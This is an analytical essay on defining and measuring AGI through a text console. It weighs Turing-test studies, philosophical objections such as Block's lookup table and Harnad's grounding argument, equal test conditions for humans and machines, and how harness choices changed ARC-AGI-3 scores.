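The evidence on long projects is now mixed. Teams of AI agents, directed by people, have worked for more than a week on a single mathematical project. Software can check each step of a proof and reject a bad one immediately, but it can't do this for the bathroom renovation. The contractor stops answering messages, the tiles go out of stock, and the customer learns only on Friday that the plumber needed to come before the tiler. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that an AI could manage the renovation.

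Todd's point about confidence held up for at least some months. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that a model gains points for correct answers, loses them for false ones and gets zero for declining to answer, so it does well by knowing a lot and declining when it doesn't know. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had ever recorded on the test but did worse than other leading models on hallucination, which means stating invented facts. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the result can't show that the weakness persists.

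The vending machine would make a good console task, because suppliers, customers and swindlers can all do business by text. An examiner would have to rerun it with both a current model and ordinary adults. Todd's claim that almost everyone would do better is plausible, but he gives no human scores.

He also mentions that AI was weaker than human experts at novel research. That is out of date in mathematics, where AI has now proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But his argument depends on ordinary abilities, such as keeping track of a bathroom, which a system that proves theorems may still lack.

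Some people reply that the intelligence is already there and developers only need to build a better harness. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in the model's own skills. Even if they aren't, he says, a harness that nobody has built yet can't make today's systems AGI.

Morris and colleagues give two conflicting answers about how much a list like Todd's counts against a system. They say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it hasn't reached a level. Yet their rating depends on performance over most tasks, which leaves room for some failures. Todd's examples show that AI's abilities are uneven, but not what share of all cognitive tasks the weak areas cover.

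### Arbitrary weights

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that giving every ability 10 points is only one of many reasonable choices, and other choices change the results a lot. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. If knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, its score would rise to 74%.

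However, the choice of weights doesn't affect what it takes to reach 100%. A system that earns every point scores 100% under any weighting, and a system that can't store memories always falls short as long as memory has some weight. The objection therefore weakens statements such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI", but not the definition itself.

There is a related objection to averaging at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average lets brilliance in one area make up for helplessness in another. Other kinds of average are less forgiving. Take a system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another:

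- The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by two, is 50%.
- The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, is 30%.
- The harmonic mean, which gives the lower score even more influence, is 18%.

Fourati uses a formula with an adjustable exponent, *p*, that covers all three. It gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, the geometric mean when *p* is 0 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. Averaging the results over the whole range from −1 to 1 gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.)

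Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. When he raised only the memory score to 30% in a simulation, the overall result improved substantially. An examiner could therefore change the verdict just by accepting a file of notes as memory. It is safer to report the whole profile alongside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, because an AI with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

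### Human tests and machine abilities

Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program that took standard IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and began as part of an undergraduate's coursework. The program recognised a few common types of question, such as finding the missing number in a sequence or the word ending that completes several words. For types it couldn't handle, the researchers credited it with the score expected from guessing. On some tests it scored above the human average of 100.

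The program couldn't do anything else. Like the law exam in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument, an IQ test is informative about a person's other abilities only because human abilities tend to correlate.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the usual correlations between abilities may not hold in AI. This is partly why they test ten abilities separately and don't treat skill at puzzles as a sign of general intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe's program would do very badly on the ten-ability test because it can't write an essay or recall a story from the day before.

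The same problem arises on a smaller scale within each ability, where a top mark in an American school exam can stand in for knowledge of chemistry. To catch models that developers have tuned to the exam, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and trying similar new ones, and they keep two sets of pattern puzzles private. These precautions help show that a model has the skill being tested, but they can't show that it will combine its skills as a job requires. Morris and colleagues would check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them, and they prefer tasks that people value in real life. Todd doubts that even a score of 100% would be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to turn into a test.

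### Nobody is good at everything

Chen and colleagues' point that no individual masters every kind of task also applies here. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they ask only for abilities that well-educated people often have, not for the combined knowledge of all of them. But full marks require much more than a typical education, including competition-level geometry, multivariable calculus, and the ability to judge musical patterns and transcribe noisy recordings. They acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, and that a college degree doesn't imply this.

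To earn full marks on the test's pattern puzzles, an AI has to reach the 90th percentile of a human population. By definition, about nine in ten people don't reach it. If AGI means scoring 100%, then most people fall short of the general intelligence required of a machine.

But most people's gaps differ in kind from GPT-5's. An accountant who can't sing in tune and has forgotten calculus still remembers this morning's meeting and which client is angry. A person who retained nothing from one day to the next would have a serious disability.

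A fairer standard would therefore set a minimum for each ability, such as the level that 19 out of 20 adults reach, without requiring excellence in any. The accountant would probably pass, but GPT-5 would fail on memory storage, whatever it scored in mathematics. To apply this standard to current models, an examiner would need results from ordinary people on the same items. Hendrycks and colleagues give human levels for some individual tests but no total for any person.

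## The view that text performance cannot establish intelligence

Whether a definition of AGI requires a fair attempt or a match with a well-educated adult, it is based on what a system does. Some philosophers and AI researchers don't think that is enough, at least when the examiner sees only text. They raise three separate objections. The first is that a machine could give good answers without thinking. The second is that words mean little to a system that has never seen or touched the things they refer to. The third is that intelligence lies in picking up new skills quickly, so a long list of finished skills is poor evidence of it.

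For most of the time since 1950 these were arguments about imaginary machines. Then a real one passed Turing's test.

### What a passed Turing test shows

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at once for up to five minutes, then had to pick the person. An AI that judges couldn't tell from a person would be picked in half its games. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

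| System | Instructions | Games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a detailed character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a detailed character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Convince the judge | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the judge | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the judge | 21% |

The character made a large difference. It was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, usually answered in fewer than five words and didn't know much about the world. Software also delayed each message to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

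The judges in Jones and Bergen's study made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they mentioned writing style more often than anything else. Jones and Bergen don't think tricks of style can account for the whole result, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a person. But they conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and doesn't measure intelligence directly.

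Behavior that helps a model pass for a person can even make it worse at a person's tasks. Judges were right unusually often when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something, so a model does better in this game if it hides its knowledge. An AI that wrote five-word replies and claimed not to know things would make no progress in the dispute with the energy supplier. The games were also short, with a median of eight messages, and nobody had to finish any work.

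Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" in language models, where what a model writes doesn't match what it does as an agent. A model might explain very well how to dispute a bill but, when given access to the mailbox, send the dispute letter without attaching the meter reading. An examiner at a text console would notice the omission because they could read the letter, which a judge in a five-minute chat would not see.

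### A machine that looks up its answers

Longer games and tougher judges would make a better test. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no test of conversation could be good enough, because a machine could pass it perfectly and still have no intelligence at all. He imagined building one like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, since there are only so many words and so much time.
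2. They keep the conversations in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second line.
4. The judge replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

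This machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man whose chess looks brilliant only because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself roughly estimates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the table would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than the number of particles in the universe.

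He answers that the machine's size doesn't matter, because he is disputing a definition of intelligence, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. If being intelligent just meant being able to answer sensibly, then anything with that ability would be intelligent, including a machine too big to exist.

The size of Block's table does matter to a more modest claim, that good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in real machines. The table is too large to build, so an examiner can be sure that no real system contains it. Chen and colleagues need only this claim, since they treat intelligence as the best explanation of what the models do.

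The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked both versions in a 2026 comment on Daily Nous. He used the lookup table against the starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Against the inference from behaviour, he argued that the best explanation has to take account of everything we know. Shoppers can tell at a glance that a pear in a grocery store is real, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing fake pears. He thinks a good answer is likewise better evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person without a phone than when it comes from a computer built by a large team of engineers.

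That is a sound reason for more caution with machines, but Maudlin goes further. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table can't show that they are, because a language model isn't a table. Block accepted that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems could have its own intelligence, even though people designed it. When a model applies the housing manager's new labels, "ghost" and "drip", to a complaint that arrived this morning, it isn't replaying a line that a programmer stored. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* adds that researchers have found mechanisms inside language models for picking up new patterns, which would be hard to explain as filling gaps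 between training examples.

Two published replies to Chen and colleagues also argue from mechanism. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. He writes that nobody fully knows how human minds work, but we do know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text from statistics. Since this explains their behaviour, in his view, there is no need to invoke intelligence as well. He would accept a system as AGI only if it did something that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

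It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, since everything a program does follows from its mechanism. The same behavior can also have true explanations at different levels. A complete account of a tenant's neurons wouldn't show that the tenant failed to understand the bill. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text also isn't enough to know what happens inside it when it predicts the next step of a proof.

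In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus support their argument with an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models reach similar answers by different processes. They also play down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, but AI's later proofs have made that judgement out of date.

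The news experiment shows more about how to test through text than about the limits of such testing. The researchers found the difference between people and models by reading what both wrote. An examiner would miss it by scoring only the final rating, but would have a good chance of finding it by also asking the AI how sure it is and why.

Even if Maudlin is right and nothing in today's models deserves to be called intelligence, the letter to the energy supplier still contains the right figures and the repaired program still runs. The console bar can therefore measure what a system can do without settling whether it thinks. This limit matters because many people who call something AGI mean that it has a mind in some sense, and a pass at the console wouldn't show that. But the limit doesn't affect AGI defined by the breadth of a system's abilities.

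Mechanism still matters to the examiner in practice. Block's imaginary table covers every possible conversation, but a real system might have stored answers to 100 familiar test tasks and be unable to do the next one. The examiner can address this by using new tasks that the developers couldn't have prepared for.

### A body and a life behind the words

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that Turing had left out too much, because people recognise, handle and sort objects as well as talk about them. Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything people can do in the real world, including conversation, so well that nobody can tell it from a person.

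One of Harnad's two reasons is the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines following written rules for answering Chinese messages. His replies could convince a pen pal that he knows Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word of them, so he concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Harnad thinks this defeats the text-only test but not the robot version, because Searle couldn't do a robot's seeing just by manipulating symbols.

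The other reason concerns how words get their meaning. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary will keep going from one unknown word to another unless they already know what some of the words refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and thought that contact with objects through the senses would solve it. He doubted that a machine could talk coherently about the world "till doomsday" from hearsay alone.

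Language models now do much of what Harnad doubted. In a dialogue with GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that he is surprised by how well ChatGPT performs, but he still denies that it understands. He suggests that it benefits from the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, who had seen cats and mats and whose sentence patterns preserve some of that grounding. If so, perception may be necessary for understanding but not for a great deal of useful work at a console.

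In *Reaping the whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) pointed out a tension in Harnad's proposal. Harnad says that no behavioural test gives even probable evidence of thought, but if so, it is unclear why adding more behaviour should help.

*Peeking behind the screen* argues that a rigorous text test is too hard to be a useful measure of machine intelligence, because only something that had lived as people live, with a body much like ours, could answer every question as a person would. This is an objection to requiring a machine to pass for a person, and the console bar has no such requirement.

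#### Can there be thought without senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the grounding argument against language models: they lack senses, real thought requires senses, and so they don't really think. He rejects the second premise.

To test it, Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. It could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It could also think about itself, about cause and effect, and about whether anything outside it exists. Chalmers sees no contradiction in such a being. He accepts that some concepts, such as red, depend on the senses, but sees little reason to think that the concept of two does. He doesn't use Helen Keller as an example, because she was deaf and blind but could still touch, smell and taste.

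If the being can also read and write, it can learn far more. It could read that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, and so come to think about him, much as people can when they know him only from the newspaper. It would still have only a partial grasp of "red" or "loud", and of what it is like to walk or dance. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models, not that they do think.

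He also notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standard exams as the version that could process images. The model is old and the exams weren't designed to test grounding, but the result doesn't suggest that sight helps much with written tasks.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted in 2020 that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it couldn't connect its words to the world. They imagined an octopus that learns to imitate people's messages. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the example, the octopus can keep up a plausible social exchange but fails when a good reply requires linking words to circumstances it can't observe.

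An examiner can check a prediction like this at a console. For example, a tenant might write that the boiler bangs like a spoon on a pipe, but only when the heating first comes on. Neither the AI nor a person at the console can hear the boiler, but the person may remember one that made a similar noise. If such memories are essential, people should give better advice than an AI that has only read about boilers. If the AI's advice is just as good, it didn't need those memories to give it, regardless of what "bang" means to the AI.

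A similar gap can arise when people leave things out of what they write. The philosopher Brian Leiter argues on his blog that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He says that judges' written opinions give the official legal reasons, but that in some cases the real reasons include political preferences or views about social policy that the judges never write down. Another commenter replies that this makes the models ignorant, not unintelligent. Ignorance may still be enough to fail the console bar. A client who wants to know how an appeal is likely to go needs the judge's real reasons, and an experienced lawyer may have a better idea of them than the model does.

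#### Stephen Hawking at the console

Chen and colleagues think the demand for a body reflects a bias people apply only to AI. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they point out that Stephen Hawking "interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech" without being any less intelligent. They add that people would also consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

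Will Conner, a commenter on the same page, thinks the comparison with Hawking is illegitimate because Hawking was an embodied human being who used technology to pursue his own goals. The text he produced came from a man who could see and hear, and who had spent his early years walking around like anyone else. Conner also says that the demand for a body rests on the idea that general intelligence requires a system to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. The demand needn't come from prejudice in favour of human bodies, he says.

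Hawking's case supports using text in a test, but not everything that Chen and colleagues conclude from it. It shows that a person can display great intelligence through a narrow channel, not that a system could acquire intelligence through that channel alone. Conner's demand for feedback is easier to meet than it may seem, because an agent at a console gets feedback whenever a program crashes or a supplier refuses a refund.

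Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that people can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, he argues, an alien that can't do them may be intelligent and still not meet their definition. They could restrict the definition to tasks that don't involve movement, but then they would have to defend the restriction.

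### Intelligence as speed of learning

Suppose the housing association teaches its sorting scheme to a clerk and an AI until both label 95% of complaints correctly. The clerk needs 20 examples and the AI needs 20,000. They would tie on a test given at the end, but in the AI researcher François Chollet's view, the clerk has shown more intelligence, provided that both started with the same amount of relevant knowledge.

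In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". His measure accounts for what is built into a system, how much experience it has had, and how far new tasks differ from what it already knows. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, he argued that ordinary tests measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. An AI that does well on a thousand kinds of console task may therefore just have had a lot of relevant training.

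Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would give up the term AGI. They include Yann LeCun, a critic of the idea that language models alone will lead to human-level AI. They say that even people aren't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who loses easily to any good chess program and seems brilliant only because other people are so bad at chess. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

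They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns. They think testing skills one by one is hopeless because the list of skills is endless.

This bears on Chen and colleagues' reply to complaints about slow learning, which compares two chess masters, one who learned quickly and one who learned slowly. The slow learner may play just as well today, but if a tournament changed the rules next month, we would expect the quick learner to cope better. Although how a system acquired its skills matters little for tasks it has already mastered, it matters a lot for tasks nobody has thought of yet, and a person's work at a console includes many of those.

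Language models can learn some things very quickly, such as the manager's three labels. It is hard to say how impressive this is on Chollet's measure, because their training data may include hundreds of similar schemes, and outsiders can rarely check. The clerk has a similar advantage, having spent decades sorting things into categories.

An examiner can still measure speed of learning through text. The examiner could invent a notation for describing repairs, give the AI and a group of adults one worked example at a time, and count how many examples each needs before getting nine out of ten new cases right. ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did well, uses a similar idea with unfamiliar environments. Tests like these address much of the complaint that breadth comes from training, because they measure what the system learns during the test.

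Goldfeder and colleagues still need a list of tasks. A system may learn notations quickly and office politics slowly, so how fast it learns depends on what it has to learn. They limit their goal to useful tasks but leave open what counts as useful. Anyone running their test would have to decide that first, and would face the same choice of tasks as an examiner at a text console.

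## Which tasks fit through a text console, and what equal terms require

For the console bar, an examiner can include any task that a person could attempt by reading and typing. That covers more than writing and programming, because people can put many other tasks into text. Some of these lose almost nothing when converted, but others lose so much that they become different and much harder tasks for the person at the console.

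### Four groups of tasks

Some parts of inspecting a damp wall for a housing association could be done perfectly well through a text console, and others only badly or not at all.

| Group | In the damp inspection | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text by nature | Writing the report | Drafting a contract, repairing a program |
| Converts with little loss | Comparing a week of humidity readings | Finding the best move in a chess position |
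| Converts with heavy loss | Judging the stain from a photograph | Solving a maze from rows of numbers |
| Doesn't convert | Pressing the plaster to feel if it is soft | Making a sandwich |

A chess position converts well to text because a few words describe all of it. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and it is White's turn. A strong player will see that moving the rook to d8 is checkmate, and a beginner can type out a small board before looking for the move.

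A photograph of the damp wall is harder to send through a text console. Someone has to describe it, and a description leaves out most of what the picture shows. It can also give away part of the answer. A describer who mentions "a tide mark about a metre up, with white crystals along the edge" has already picked out the details that point to water rising from the ground. The examiner could avoid this by sending the colour values of every pixel, but a 12-megapixel photograph would become 36 million numbers, which no person could interpret.

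A maze keeps all its information when someone turns it into numbers, but people lose the ability to see it. Here 1 is a wall and 0 is open floor:

```
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 0 0 0
1 1 0 1 0 1 1
1 0 0 0 0 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

You can get from the left edge to the right with a finger and some patience. It is easier with hashes for walls and dots for floor:

```
#######
...#...
##.#.##
#....##
#######
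```

Both versions are text and contain the same information. An examiner who gives people only the numbers makes the task harder than the console requires.

No console layout would let a person make a sandwich. They could write a recipe or order a sandwich from a café, but those are different tasks. Todd also classes sandwich-making as a physical ability, separate from the cognitive tasks on his list. Leaving it out of a console test is fair because neither the person nor the AI can do it there. It would be unfair to excuse the AI but give the person credit for making a sandwich away from the console. An AI that passes the test may still be useless for physical work, and the housing association will still need someone to press the plaster.

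### Why conversion can favour the machine

An adult can often follow a drawn maze by eye but has to read a grid of numbers piece by piece. A language model working through text never sees the drawing, so it loses nothing when the maze is presented as a grid. DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, treats text as a separate channel of perception that today's AI systems have and people don't. People take in writing through another sense, usually sight or touch, while a model receives the characters directly, already divided into short pieces. The framework describes this as in one sense an easier version of reading, but models can struggle with spelling, and small changes to a text can disrupt their performance.

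If an AI beats adults at a maze written as several thousand numbers, the result may only show that adults are bad at reading long rows of digits. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies an old distinction from cognitive science to such cases. It separates competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular test and also depends on whether the test lets them use that ability. The adults may be competent at finding routes and still perform badly on the number maze.

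Firestone argues for "species-fair" comparisons. A researcher can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Testing a person at a text console does the second. That is fair if the examiner only wants to know what each can do at a console. If the examiner wants to know which is better at finding routes, the person should have the drawing.

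Many people care about the console bar because they think it bears on general intelligence, which is a matter of competence. For them, winning any number of badly converted picture puzzles would be poor evidence that an AI matches people. Naturally text-based tasks give much better evidence, because people already do them by reading and writing.

### Conditions to equalise or declare

Two people can also get very different results on the same text task if one has an afternoon and a search engine and the other has ten minutes and neither. DeepMind's researchers say that people in a human baseline should get the same instructions as the AI, the same worked examples, the same way of responding and the same external tools. An examiner at a console has a longer list to check:

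- Instructions: a harness may include pages of advice that the person never sees.
- Tools: a programming language makes many hard sums easy.
- Internet access: a question about a medieval war tests memory without it and searching with it.
- Time: a model can type a page in seconds and work all night.
- Cost: a developer may spend hundreds of dollars on a task for which a human tester earns thirteen.
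- Practice: a model may have trained on thousands of similar tasks.
- Memory between sessions: a person who returns on Tuesday remembers Monday.
- Number of tries: the best of five attempts is usually better than the only one.

The number of attempts allowed can change a result greatly. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of repairing a certain program each time it tries. If its attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%, so it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A person with a 60% chance and a single try would look worse than the AI, despite being twice as likely to succeed on each try.

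The examiner can make most of these conditions equal, but not practice, because nobody can give a person a language model's training data or take it away from the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a sign of such practice in Gemini 3's reasoning on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles in which numbers stand for colours. The model matched the numbers to the right colours, although the prompt gave no colour code and didn't name the test. It had presumably met many such puzzles in training. The examiner can disclose a problem like this and reduce it with new tasks, but can't remove it.

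Internet access has also become harder to equalise, because a person with an open connection can now ask an AI system for the answer. If the examiner allows this, the human baseline partly measures another AI. The examiner could block chatbots and still allow search engines and manuals, though search engines may also show AI-written answers.

DeepMind's researchers would test the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may be impossible to separate. The researchers admit that a model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This matters less for the console bar, which concerns what the system gets done, but equal terms require that the person have the calculator too.

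#### Human ability depends on tools

A reader of Todd's post objected more generally that any definition of AGI that refers to human ability seems arbitrary, because human ability varies by orders of magnitude with tools and time. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and far more again with the software Mathematica.

The objection holds against claims such as "this AI is at human level in mathematics" when they don't specify what tools the humans had. A console test can partly answer it, because the examiner decides what tools are on the console. If both sides have the same software and the same two hours, the comparison is definite, even though another examiner could have chosen differently.

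People given the same tools still differ in how much they can do with them. A programmer at a console could write a short script that solves a large number maze almost instantly. Most adults couldn't, so having a programming language wouldn't help them. The choice of reference person therefore matters more on a well-equipped console than on a bare one.

### How people and models play ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because ARC Prize tested members of the public as well as models, and described the conditions for both. It has 135 puzzle games, each with several levels. The board has 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures so that players couldn't rely on knowledge from outside the game.

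People saw the ARC-AGI-3 board in colour, but according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), models get a text version of it after each action, along with the number of the current level. A board has 4,096 squares, so the game, like the number maze, loses a lot when converted to text, at least for people.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people and AI received identical information. The contents of the board were the same, but the format was different. People saw a coloured board, so their scores can't show how they would have done with 4,096 numbers at a console.

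The text format doesn't seem to be why early models did poorly. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University, so it could work with the text board. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that a harness designed around known games can produce excellent scores on those games and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

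The other conditions were partly equal:

| Condition | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Board | In colour, on a screen | As text |
| Instructions | The available actions, but no rules or goals | The same |
| Tools | None | None in the standard harness |
| Memory during a game | Their own | Its notes, or its earlier reasoning, depending on the harness |
| Limit | 30 minutes a game | Five times the human baseline of actions on each level |
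| Cost | About $13 a game, plus $5 for each win | Roughly $340 to $475 a game |

The last figures for Astra are ARC Prize's total costs divided by 55, the number of games in the set it used. They are only a rough guide because they compare a tester's pay with the price of computing.

#### What a score of 100% means

ARC Prize scores a model by how few actions it needs. For each level, it takes the median number of actions used by the people who finished, divides it by the model's number of actions, and squares the result. If the median is 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model gets (10/20)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

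Later levels have more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that matched the person on the first four levels but never finished the fifth would get 10 of the 15 points, or 67%. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 63% of the games or is 63% as intelligent as a person.

The human baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. In its results for the 25 public games, testers won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimated from the public records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the scale used for models.

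ARC-AGI-3 offers at least two possible reference people. The median person among those who finished each level scores about 100%, and the average tester scores about half that.

### Two harnesses and two scores

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed by looking at the screen. The company found that a likely reason was ARC Prize's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which holds at most 42 complete boards, and a game can take hundreds of moves.

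A person in the same position would forget, after every move, why they had made it. They would then have to work out the game again from a list of moves and a few of their own notes.

OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and the harness summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the model was the same and the new settings added no information about the games. The new score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

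ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways itself, and the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the reasoning preserved, the amount of effort ARC Prize told the model to put into each move hardly mattered, and scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six settings. In the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

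Astra's notes show how a model can turn a visual game into text that suits it. In one game it recorded its position and state as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Elsewhere it invented a shorthand for the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. Coordinates like these may well have helped the model plan its moves, but a person who saw the coloured board would have little reason to work them out.

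#### Which score answers the console question?

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness score compares models from different companies on the same simple interface. The other score shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, using only its own notes.

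The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the more informative one. Its headline is right about the gap between the scores, since the same model produced both. But even without the extra memory, the improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is large, since that model scored only 7.8% in the standard harness.

For the console bar, 99.9% is closer to a fair comparison. The examiner compares a person with a whole AI system, and the person remembers their reasoning from one keypress to the next. To test whether the AI can work out an unfamiliar game, the examiner should let it remember its reasoning too. Withholding that memory would make sense in a test of how well the AI takes notes.

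Some harnesses should still be ruled out. François Chollet, who helped found ARC Prize, proposed a sensible rule after OpenAI published its July results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. Preserved reasoning meets that condition. The same rule would suit a console test, because results from a harness with special instructions for billing disputes would reflect the designer's work more than the AI's ability.

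ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting where the patrols would go. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such tools. If a console let both sides run programs, Astra could work this way, but the human scores would have to come from people with the same software.

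Code can also make up for an awkward format. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to an entry that gives a small open-source model the state of the game as program variables, which the model writes code to examine. A human programmer could do the same with the number maze, but someone who can't program would still have to read the digits.

The choice of harness may matter less than the headlines suggest if the reference person is the average tester. Even with only its notes, Astra probably did better than the average person who came to the test centre. It scored 62.7% on games that ARC Prize describes as significantly harder than the public ones, for people as well as AI. The average tester scored 48% on the public games and would probably score lower on the harder ones. But to match the median person among those who finished each level, Astra needs the harness that preserves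 its reasoning.

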